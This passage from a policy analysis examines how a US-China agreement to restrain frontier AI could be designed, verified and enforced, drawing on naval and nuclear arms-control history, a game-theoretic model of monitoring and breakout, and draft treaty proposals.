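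Which side an equal limit favors also depends on what is being limited. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers have world-class talent and that a shortage of compute holds them back. An equal cap on total compute would therefore remove the main American advantage. An equal cap on the compute used in each training run would preserve most of it, because the United States could still do more runs, test more ideas and serve more customers. American negotiators would therefore probably prefer a cap per run, while Chinese negotiators would prefer a cap on the total. A combination might suit both sides, such as an equal cap on capability that lets the United States keep more chips.

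A frozen gap in capability becomes less safe for the leader as compute grows. In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. It would take longer than six because the follower gets about 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. If both sides paused but kept adding chips, a follower that secretly resumed after a year would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7, even though the gap in capability had stayed the same during the pause. If the United States wanted to preserve its margin of time, it would have to limit chips as well.

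Closing the gap in compute shortens that margin further. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The terms most attractive to China could therefore leave the United States less time to react to cheating, and a more equal deal would need better monitoring. Gan's numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly knowledge spreads, but greater equality would still reduce reaction time under other plausible assumptions.

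Plan A accepts much of this risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together at the same rate, and it expects the enforced tie to appeal to China. In Forethought's account, the United States would have 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China 20%. The American advantage would have shrunk from 10:1 to 1.75:1, close to the ratio the United States and Japan accepted for battleships in 1922. Forethought worries that if the deal then broke down, China would be in a much better position to win than it is today.

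### What the Washington Naval Treaty limited and what it left out

In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the leading powers scrap many of their largest warships. The treaty they signed the following February divided the tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) among the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

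Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made the smaller Japanese fleet safer close to home. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, also thought that an open race against American industry would leave Japan further behind. The same reasoning might lead China to accept less than parity in compute.

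But the ratio also gave Japanese opponents of the treaty a grievance that was easy to explain. A group of naval officers known as the Fleet Faction campaigned against the treaty, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A fixed ratio in AI would give Chinese opponents the same argument, since Beijing already fears permanent second place. A ratio that moved toward parity on agreed dates might last longer, though it would give American opponents a grievance.

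The Washington treaty stopped the race in battleships, but competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns without limiting how many a country could build, and navies responded by building cruisers up to the permitted size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a limit because Britain and the United States disagreed about which cruisers it should cover. The London Naval Treaty limited cruiser numbers in 1930, eight years after the Washington treaty.

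If the United States and China capped the size of training runs but not their number, they would repeat the mistake made with cruisers in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. Each could run many projects just below the cap and compete to produce the best model. They could also move chips from training into running models for longer, coordinating thousands of agents, or automating research, or into military programs, particularly if the agreement exempted them. Both governments could do all of this and truthfully report that they had obeyed the cap.

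The battleships that the treaty limited also turned out to matter less than its designers expected. Aircraft carriers, some of which the United States and Japan converted from unfinished capital ships, were more important in the Pacific war. The treaty did limit carriers, but most admirals in 1922 still regarded battleships as the core of a fleet. Large initial training runs may likewise matter less to AI than the designers of an agreement expect. Goemans and colleagues observe that these runs already account for a smaller share of progress than before. An eight-year delay in extending the limits would be far too long for AI.

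A restraint body might not need to limit everything from the start. The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the most expensive arms competition of its day, and demanding an agreement on cruisers as well might have prevented any treaty. Whether a partial limit on AI is worthwhile depends on how developers use the compute it frees. If a cap on training runs led them to spend more compute on serving customers and making existing systems safer, both countries would be better off. If they spent it on AI-run research instead, the cap could cause the acceleration it was meant to prevent. AI-run research should therefore be the first activity added to a training cap, even though it is one of the hardest to define.

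## Detecting a breach in time to answer it

The powers that limited battleships in 1922 needed no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check the limit, as Coe and Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Developers can train an AI model in a few months, inside a building that looks like any other data center. Two rivals that limited AI would therefore find cheating harder to detect and might have less time to answer it. A state's response window is the time it has to detect and answer a breakout before the resulting lead becomes decisive.

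### What inspectors would have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND that has not yet gone through peer review, divide the verification of large-scale AI work into four claims. A country complies if all four are true:

1. Its declared models and their outputs came from the training and use it describes.
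2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, follow the rules.
3. Its known data centers did no other large-scale work.
4. It has no hidden data centers or large, scattered collections of chips.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors would expose a false declaration 90% of the time but find a hidden data center only 20% of the time, the government would build the hidden data center.

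Declarations come first, because inspectors need something to compare with what they find. But the UN brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

To find hidden computing power, Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips instead of searching for secret data centers. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a cheater may not need a building large enough for a satellite to spot. Chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. According to the UN brief, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. Inspectors would count a country's chips once and then make sure that none disappeared. Even a small error in the first count could leave out enough chips to train a frontier model. If a country owned five million AI chips and its records were off by 2%, nobody could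 account for 100,000 of them.

Inspectors can locate a chip more easily than they can determine what it is computing. In compute accounting, a data center records its work to show that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how the data center used 7 million of those hours, the remaining 200,000 are equivalent to fewer than 300 chips running all month. To check the records, a verifier would rerun a sample of the declared work and see whether the results matched.

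Verifying limits on AI research also requires other kinds of evidence. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, and cautions that some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable. Inspectors can monitor the chips used in large experiments, but a researcher who improves an algorithm on paper leaves much less evidence.

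### Which methods are ready?

Physical inspection is the most practical method today. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes inspectors who count chips, check them for tampering and set up cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaties. Inspectors could begin almost as soon as governments let them in. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include monitoring devices in or around the chips.

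| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | How many chips a site has and whether anyone has tampered with them | Ready, given access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach | Ready, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Any kind of breach, including hidden sites | In use, but hard for others to confirm |
| Slower connections between groups of chips | That the chips cannot efficiently join a large training run | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
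| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much computing took place | Needs better analysis and secure equipment |
| Network taps | What data the chips exchanged | Needs development and testing |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip actually did | Basic versions exist, but insecure chips may need replacing |

The methods that rely on people work best against large projects. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. A project known to 200 people would have an 87% chance of being reported that year, but one known to 20 people would have only an 18% chance. A government could lower these odds by choosing loyal staff or threatening staff members' families, so Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear.

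Technical monitoring would depend less on anyone's loyalty, but it has not been shown to work against a determined government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software can recognize AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. That figure comes from tests with cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the software against users who try to fool it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude that power readings alone constrain hidden computing only weakly. With further checks, they find, a verifier could at best rule out hidden work above about 6% of a machine's capacity. In a data center with 100,000 chips, 6% is equivalent to 6,000 chips.

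Several imperfect methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. If three methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a breach and worked independently, at least one would expose it 66% of the time. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for this reason. The researchers found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the devices until research makes substantial progress.

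Most of the equipment has not been built. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could quickly add to their existing data centers. IFP recommends that the US government and industry set up a consortium to develop prototypes and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. It also recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. This work commits neither side to a limit, so it could begin before they agree on one.

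Verification also becomes harder as the limit falls. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for recent hardware, then 2,000 chips running for two months perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP that fell by two-thirds a year to keep pace with better algorithms would drop below that total within a year. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller projects, which errors in their methods could hide.

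If inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing, they can still check that the chips are off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require countries to power off any AI chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Barnett also treats this as a last resort, because a country would lose all the harmless services its chips provide. Better verification would therefore make restraint safer and let countries keep more of those services.

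### Why a compliant state may refuse inspectors

A government may reject inspections even if it intends to comply. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side being inspected. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements. For instance, if the United States needed a 60% chance of detecting a breach, but China could safely permit only enough access for a 40% chance, no level of monitoring would satisfy both.

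Iraq is the clearest example. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to investigate that office, because it had also concealed the weapons programs. But the United States was trying to bring down Saddam's government, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he also had good reason to keep inspectors out. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. American officials could make the same mistake if China refused to open a military data center.

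Between the world wars, Britain had a different reason to resist inspections. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing "the bareness of the cupboard". China might likewise not want the United States to learn how many working chips it has. The number could be embarrassingly small, or it could show how well smuggling works.

The trade-off could be severe for AI because data centers hold several kinds of secrets in one place. An inspector who learned how a frontier model was trained could help a rival copy it, and one who learned a site's layout and defenses could help a rival sabotage it. The same chips may also switch from serving ordinary customers to running a military project within a day. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains that when a technology has both civilian and military uses, states may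 want to limit the military competition without losing the civilian benefits. Inspectors of AI must therefore distinguish military from civilian use without seeing too much of either.

Inspections would also affect the two countries differently. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials in the Cold War favored inspections partly because the United States was already easier to observe than the Soviet Union. American journalists, courts and investors already reveal a good deal about American AI companies, so Washington might learn more from inspections than Beijing would. But American companies have more advanced models to protect.

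### Checks that give away less

In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections of their own facilities either. The two sides later agreed on narrower checks. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Some cheating would have been possible, but both governments thought the checks were good enough and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

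Engineers hope to do something similar for AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report, makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It describes a scheme in which countries would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centers, and both sides would inspect and approve a separate data center to analyze what the hardware recorded. That center could rerun part of a declared training run and report only whether the results matched, so inspectors would learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the model or the code.

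The draft treaty would adapt inspections to each site. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. This would protect secrets, but the sites a rival fears most would rely most on the least proven technology.

Both sides would have to trust the monitoring equipment. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Chinese officials could reasonably fear that a monitoring chip from the same companies contained a backdoor. American officials would have the same fear about a Chinese device. Separate monitoring devices are easier for both sides to examine than the AI chips they monitor, which is one reason Baker and colleagues include them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later checks, though the gateway's design is still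 schematic.

A neutral organization could also send its own inspectors and report only whether each side was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle, but both governments would have to believe that the organization was impartial and that their rival's spies had not infiltrated it. Iraq had reason to suspect that spies had infiltrated the inspection teams sent there.

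These replies also affect the response window. In Gan's model, if the follower learned from the leader at half the rate, it would need almost 15 months instead of 12 to catch up with a leader that had halted. Inspections that leaked American methods would speed up that learning, leaving the United States less time to respond to the cheating they were meant to detect.

### How much monitoring would deter a breakout?

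In the same working paper, from November 2026, Gan calculates how much monitoring two governments would need to prevent cheating and how much they would be willing to pay for. The leader and the follower each choose to pause or advance, and they value the possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | T = 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
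| Both pause | C = 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| Both race | R = 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S = 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. If both pause or both race, they share control equally, so the outcome is worth 1 + 2 = 3 to each. If one breaks out successfully, it gets survival and full control, worth 5, while its rival gets only survival, worth 1. The first number in each calculation is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 90% if both pause, 80% if one advances and 60% if both do. The last number is the loss from developing AI (0.8) or delaying (0.2). Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

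With monitoring, a country that cheats takes a gamble. If its rival finds out within the response window, the rival restarts its own program and both end up in a race worth 1.0. If not, the cheater gets 3.2. Let u be the probability that a breakout goes undetected throughout the window. A country does at least as well by complying if

3.2u + 1.0(1 − u) ≤ 2.5,

so u can be no higher than 1.5/2.2, or about 68%. Monitoring therefore has to catch a cheater only 32% of the time to remove the incentive to cheat. Gan assumes that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. Over a window of w months, the chance of no finding is u = e^(−mw), which gives the minimum rate

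m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w.

For a 12-month window, the minimum rate is 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would take an average of 31 months to discover a breach.

At that detection rate, a government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. To limit a breakout's chance of success to no more than 10%, the United States would need 0.19 findings a month, six times as many.

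Monitoring must also leave each side better off than it would be in a race. Joint restraint is worth 1.5 more to each side than a race, and in the example every unit of m reduces that gain by 27. Neither side will therefore agree to more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. This rate is enough to deter cheating when the window is 12 months, but too low for a government that wants the 90% protection. The minimum rate needed for deterrence equals this maximum when the window is 6.9 months. If either side has less time than that to respond to a breakout, the monitoring needed for deterrence would more than cancel the gain from the agreement.

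### Why the response window shrinks during a pause

If both countries keep adding chips during a pause, a follower that cheats later catches up faster, and deterring it then takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Minimum monitoring (findings per month) | Payoff from joint restraint, after monitoring costs |
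|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Month 18.9 is the last point at which both sides would accept enough monitoring. By month 24, enough monitoring would still be technically possible, but it would give each side a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from a race.

A deadline for detecting breaches can therefore become too slow during the agreement. Suppose inspectors promise to find any breach within ten months. That is soon enough at first, when the follower needs 12 months to catch up. A year later the follower needs only 8.61 months, so it could pull ahead before the breach is found. The agreement would have to require faster detection each year or end before the catch-up time became too short.

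Preparing a response also uses up part of the window. Cooperation lasts only until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart its program, and only until month 10.9 if it needs two. A government that wants a pause to last should therefore keep enough staff and equipment ready to resume quickly, although its rival might see this as preparation for a breakout.

The two countries can also make the agreement last longer by matching their safety research. Gan supposes that the follower promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and that inspectors verify this along with the pause. In the simulation of a 36-month pause, matched research cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32%. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of joint restraint from 2.5 to about 2.6. This makes breaking out less tempting and both sides willing to pay more for monitoring. They can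 then manage with a window of 5.4 months instead of 6.9, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

### Which results survive other assumptions?

The date of 18.9 months depends heavily on invented numbers. Gan's own variations move it in both directions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when the scheduled restart is too close for a breakout to succeed |
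| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to develop from automated coding to surpassing top experts | 19.1 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower is six months behind but has equal compute | Never |
| The leader could also gain a decisive lead by cheating for 12 months | 12.4 |

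The direction of change still holds. As long as compute keeps growing and capability stays frozen, the later a follower cheats, the less time it will need to catch up. Gan proves this without relying on the particular payoffs. The cost of monitoring matters most between near equals. Deterring a follower with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so halving the cost of monitoring makes an otherwise unreachable agreement possible, at least at first.

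The argument is weaker on the cost of monitoring. At 27 per unit, each side spends 57% of its gain from cooperation on monitoring from the first day. Coe and Vaynman think the budget for inspectors is usually negligible compared with the cost of arms or war. In their model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal no other useful secrets, even when one side can arm quickly and the other can respond only slowly. Perfect monitoring would expose cheating at once, so the slower side would be no worse off than if it had never signed. If AI inspections are that cheap and effective, the shrinking window may never end an agreement.

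Gan counts the resources that monitoring consumes but not the secrets it exposes, while Coe and Vaynman do the reverse. AI verification could consume many resources and expose many secrets, particularly if countries have to replace chips or switch them off. Nobody has produced a realistic estimate, which would have to include the inspectors' salaries, the lost computing and the risk of theft.

Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader during the pause is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out all 36 months pulls ahead. But the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6, because it has far more compute once it restarts. A brief lead would therefore matter only if the follower could use it before the leader caught up, for example to disable the leader's data centers. If winning means reaching the most advanced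 level first, the follower has little to gain by cheating, and the United States could worry less about a Chinese breakout.

The benefits of a pause depend on when the danger ends. If it ends as soon as one country safely develops AI that surpasses top experts, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone, a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country's program remains dangerous until it does the same, the risk after the same pause is 79%. A pause that ended in a renewed race might therefore accomplish little.

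Racing remains an equilibrium even under a well-monitored agreement, so the two governments need some confidence in each other as well as adequate inspections. Gan's paper is new work by a single economist and has not been tested against real negotiations or measurements of AI progress. It is most useful for showing which quantities negotiators would need to measure.

### Would the injured side respond?

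Detecting a breach deters cheating only if the injured side would rather respond than do nothing. With Gan's payoffs, that side would respond, because restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But if the risk of catastrophe in a race were 80% instead of 40%, a race would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2. A country that discovered a breach would then prefer to wait and accept second place, and its rival, knowing this, could cheat openly.

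The same problem arises when Gan uses the simulation's own risks, which put the danger of an immediate race at 80%. At first, no amount of monitoring can deter the follower, because racing is too dangerous for the leader to threaten it believably. Racing becomes safe enough to threaten after 6.1 months of safety research, but by month 10.4 the window is too short, so the agreement works for only about four months. If the danger is much lower, the leader's threat is believable from the beginning, but joint restraint is worth so little that the agreement lasts almost no time unless monitoring becomes cheaper.

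False alarms would make a government more reluctant to respond. Gan assumes that every finding is true and that both sides know it. Suppose instead that China has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and that monitoring would catch cheating 32% of the time and raise a false alarm in 5% of honest years. An alarm would then be right only about 25% of the time. Few presidents would restart a dangerous race on that evidence. If a second, independent method with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, the probability of cheating would rise to 68%, but waiting for it would use up some of the time available to respond.

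The United States could prepare a more limited response in advance, and China might have less reason to doubt that it would follow through. In Gan's simulations, a leader can stay ahead of a follower that races at full speed without doing the same. If the leader spends 2.5% of its compute on making AI more capable, instead of 50%, the risk of catastrophe is 57%, compared with 80% in an all-out race. But its lead shrinks to less than three months at one point.

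China could not answer an American breakout in the same way, because it would already be behind and would have fewer chips. Even if it fully restarted its own program, it might fall further behind each month. To deter the United States, it would probably need penalties outside AI, such as trade restrictions, that hurt quickly enough to stop the American program before the lead became decisive.

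## Who would decide, and how the agreement would be revised or ended

Monitoring can alert the two governments to a possible breach, but someone still has to decide whether it is one and what to do about it. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal identified five choices states make when they create an institution: membership (who belongs), scope (which issues it covers), centralization (which tasks a common body performs), control (how members make decisions) and flexibility (how the rules can change). Snidal later co-wrote the 2023 paper on the four AI institutions.

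Koremenos and her co-authors linked these choices to the problems states face. They expected states to restrict membership when cheating is tempting, and to centralize information when they can't easily observe each other. They also expected states to want flexible rules and more control over decisions when nobody knows how circumstances will change.

All three conditions apply to the United States and China. The theory therefore suggests a small body with strong shared monitoring, a veto for each side and terms that can change quickly. But the veto would let either government block a change that the other considered urgent.

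### How the Standing Consultative Commission handled disputes

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers in a separate agreement. They set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions about both agreements. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to meet in private at least twice a year. The commission could discuss suspected breaches, exchange information, agree on procedures for dismantling weapons and consider amendments. It had no inspectors and could not rule against either country.

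It worked fairly well in the 1970s. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos made the silos hard to observe, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. In 1976, the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers. It promised to finish by June and, until then, to begin no more sea trials of submarines carrying the replacement missiles. It kept both promises. The remedy was proportionate and easy to check, and neither country had to threaten to leave the agreement.

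The Krasnoyarsk radar was a much harder case. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that they could not easily guide a nationwide missile defense. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction deep inside Siberia. The Soviets told the commission that it was for tracking objects in space, but the Americans did not believe them. The commission could not inspect the site or settle the disagreement.

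The United States later refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union dismantled its radar at Krasnoyarsk. In 1989, six years after the radar's discovery, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that it violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and his government agreed to take it down. The delay did little harm because the radar was never finished, but a dispute over a secret AI training run might have to end within weeks.

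New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The commission and the inspections both depended on the wider relationship between the two countries. Russia stopped inspections of its sites in August 2022 and postponed a meeting of the commission that November. It suspended participation in the treaty in 2023, amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A commission can settle misunderstandings between governments that want to keep an agreement, but it can't make a government want to keep one.

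### The 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at MIRI published in November 2025, contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one-twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Developers could use at most 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods from an approved list.

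Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could reach the 10²² threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A small company could therefore do modest work without supervision but would struggle to train a prohibited model.

The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and his co-authors concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that if the agreement limited only computing, better algorithms would still make AI too dangerous. Officials would have to decide which research is banned, and many useful techniques would be hard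 to classify.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. The Council's own initiatives would require consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would run monitoring and adjust the technical rules. The head of the technical body could change a training threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

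This emergency power would help with the sudden algorithmic jumps that make a fixed cap too loose. But a country that had just found a better algorithm could wait 30 days and then refuse to keep the tighter cap. The two governments could prevent this by keeping the tighter cap in force until both agreed to lift it. They would then have to trust the head of the technical body with much more power, which might make them less willing to sign.

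Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and that the treaty would give up the American lead. They outline gradual steps toward it, starting with a joint declaration that could include a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They answer the objection that monitoring researchers and data centers would help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence would concentrate power even more. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is close, because otherwise the treaty would create new means of surveillance to prevent something that was not about to happen.

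### The deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* on July 9, 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. The AI Futures Project says that without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

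In the scenario, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones. They move the chips to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. Astral Codex Ten, whose writer contributed to the scenario, reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that if China hid the remaining 1.5%, a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

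Existing companies continue to train models, but they must publish their research. This is almost the opposite of the 2025 draft, which would stop such research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, supports the idea on the grounds that people could learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them. The risk is that publication can't be undone, and a hidden project or a third country could use the same discoveries without accepting the restrictions.

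In the scenario, AI progress pauses from 2035 to 2040 at roughly the level of the most able humans. AI systems at that level work on safety inside closely guarded data centers. Once people are confident that the systems share human goals, they give AI final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, while political leaders still make ordinary policy. Each government would need to be sure that the AI holding those powers was not secretly loyal to the other government, which is harder to establish than whether a data center has exceeded a cap.

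The scenario is less definite about how the two governments decide what to allow. The AI Futures Project describes an outcome in which practices are banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe. A critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that this merely gives powerful countries better information before they use force or pressure to get their way. Planned Obsolescence instead describes Plan A as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier AI.

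The critic is right that information cannot replace a decision rule. If the weights were votes, with 45% for the United States, 35% for China and 20% for everyone else, the United States and its allies could outvote China on anything, which China would be unlikely to accept. But the Standing Consultative Commission also relied on bargaining, and better information helped it settle several disputes. Bargaining is inadequate when a suspected breach requires a response before the two sides can agree.

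Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification does not determine who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds or who inspects military sites. Friedman expects Washington to reject the concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Beijing to regard a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment.

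In the scenario, several alarming advances convince American leaders that they cannot control AI while the race continues. But Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the scenario assumes America will act wisely, while requiring other countries to behave realistically. Friedman's objection concerns this assumed American decision. A frightening accident could make the decision more likely, but the scenario offers little evidence that it would.

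| Design choice | Standing Consultative Commission | 2025 draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | United States and Soviet Union | Open to all, with the two leaders in charge | The two leaders, joined later by others with little say |
| Scope | Missile defenses and long-range missiles | Training, research and chips | Frontier AI, chips and eventually AI-driven industry |
| Centralization | Private meetings, no inspectors | A technical body, plus each leader's own intelligence | Each side's auditors in the other's data centers |
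| Control | Both must agree | Both must agree, and either can veto technical decisions | Bargaining, mainly between the two leaders |
| Flexibility | Agreed amendments and five-yearly reviews | Emergency changes for 30 days and three-yearly reviews | A ceiling that rises, then a pause |

### Who rules on a breach?

Under the 2025 draft, a state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could order a challenge inspection, and the state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the best case, they could enter about six days after the complaint.

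The Council could order an inspection only by consensus, so China could block the inspection of a suspected hidden data center on its territory, and the United States could do the same. A ruling that either country had broken the treaty would presumably also need consensus. The procedure is therefore fast when both countries want to clear up a misunderstanding, but it may not work at all when one of them is cheating.

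The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a better rule for deciding whether they happen. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's executive council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. A council of two could not copy this directly because nobody would be left to vote, but it could give each side a fixed number of inspection requests a year that the other could not refuse. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, which would limit harassment and spying.

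Another option is to let a joint technical team report its findings without needing approval from either government. Each government would then decide for itself whether the findings justified a response. The draft comes close to this by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects. Such a report couldn't force either side to act, but it would make it harder for a government to deny a breach or invent one.

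A government can obstruct a dispute system even when it cannot veto individual rulings, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members automatically adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The United States instead blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and the appeals body stopped working in December 2019. A restraint body would need a way to continue operating if one side refused to approve new inspectors and officials, such as letting the current ones stay in office.

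### Responses that both sides agree in advance

The draft's voting rules don't match the severity of its penalties. The Council would need consensus to order extra monitoring, demand that a state give up chips or call for sanctions. But a single state with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks on a data center to military strikes. The state would have to try milder measures first, except in an emergency, and the Council would review its action only afterward.

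Scher and his co-authors want to make deterrence explicit and describe force as a last resort. Other parties would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as provocation. Neither China nor the United States is likely to keep that promise if the other's missiles destroy one of its data centers. A threat of force may be more believable against a small country without nuclear weapons, but between the two leading states it would make a false alarm extremely dangerous.

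The two governments could instead agree on smaller responses before either had cheated:

| Finding | Response available to the other side |
|---|---|
| A late or incomplete declaration | Demand an explanation within five days |
| Chips whose use inspectors can't confirm | Require the owner to switch them off until they can |
| One training run above the cap | Do a run of the same size, or have the offender cancel later runs |
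| A large hidden project | Suspend the limit and restart its own program |

If China trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁴, the United States could respond by training one of the same size without abandoning the cap. Alternatively, China could give up its next three permitted runs. The second remedy is safer because it does not add another dangerous model, but China would have to cooperate. This remedy resembles the halt in submarine trials that the Soviet Union accepted in 1976.

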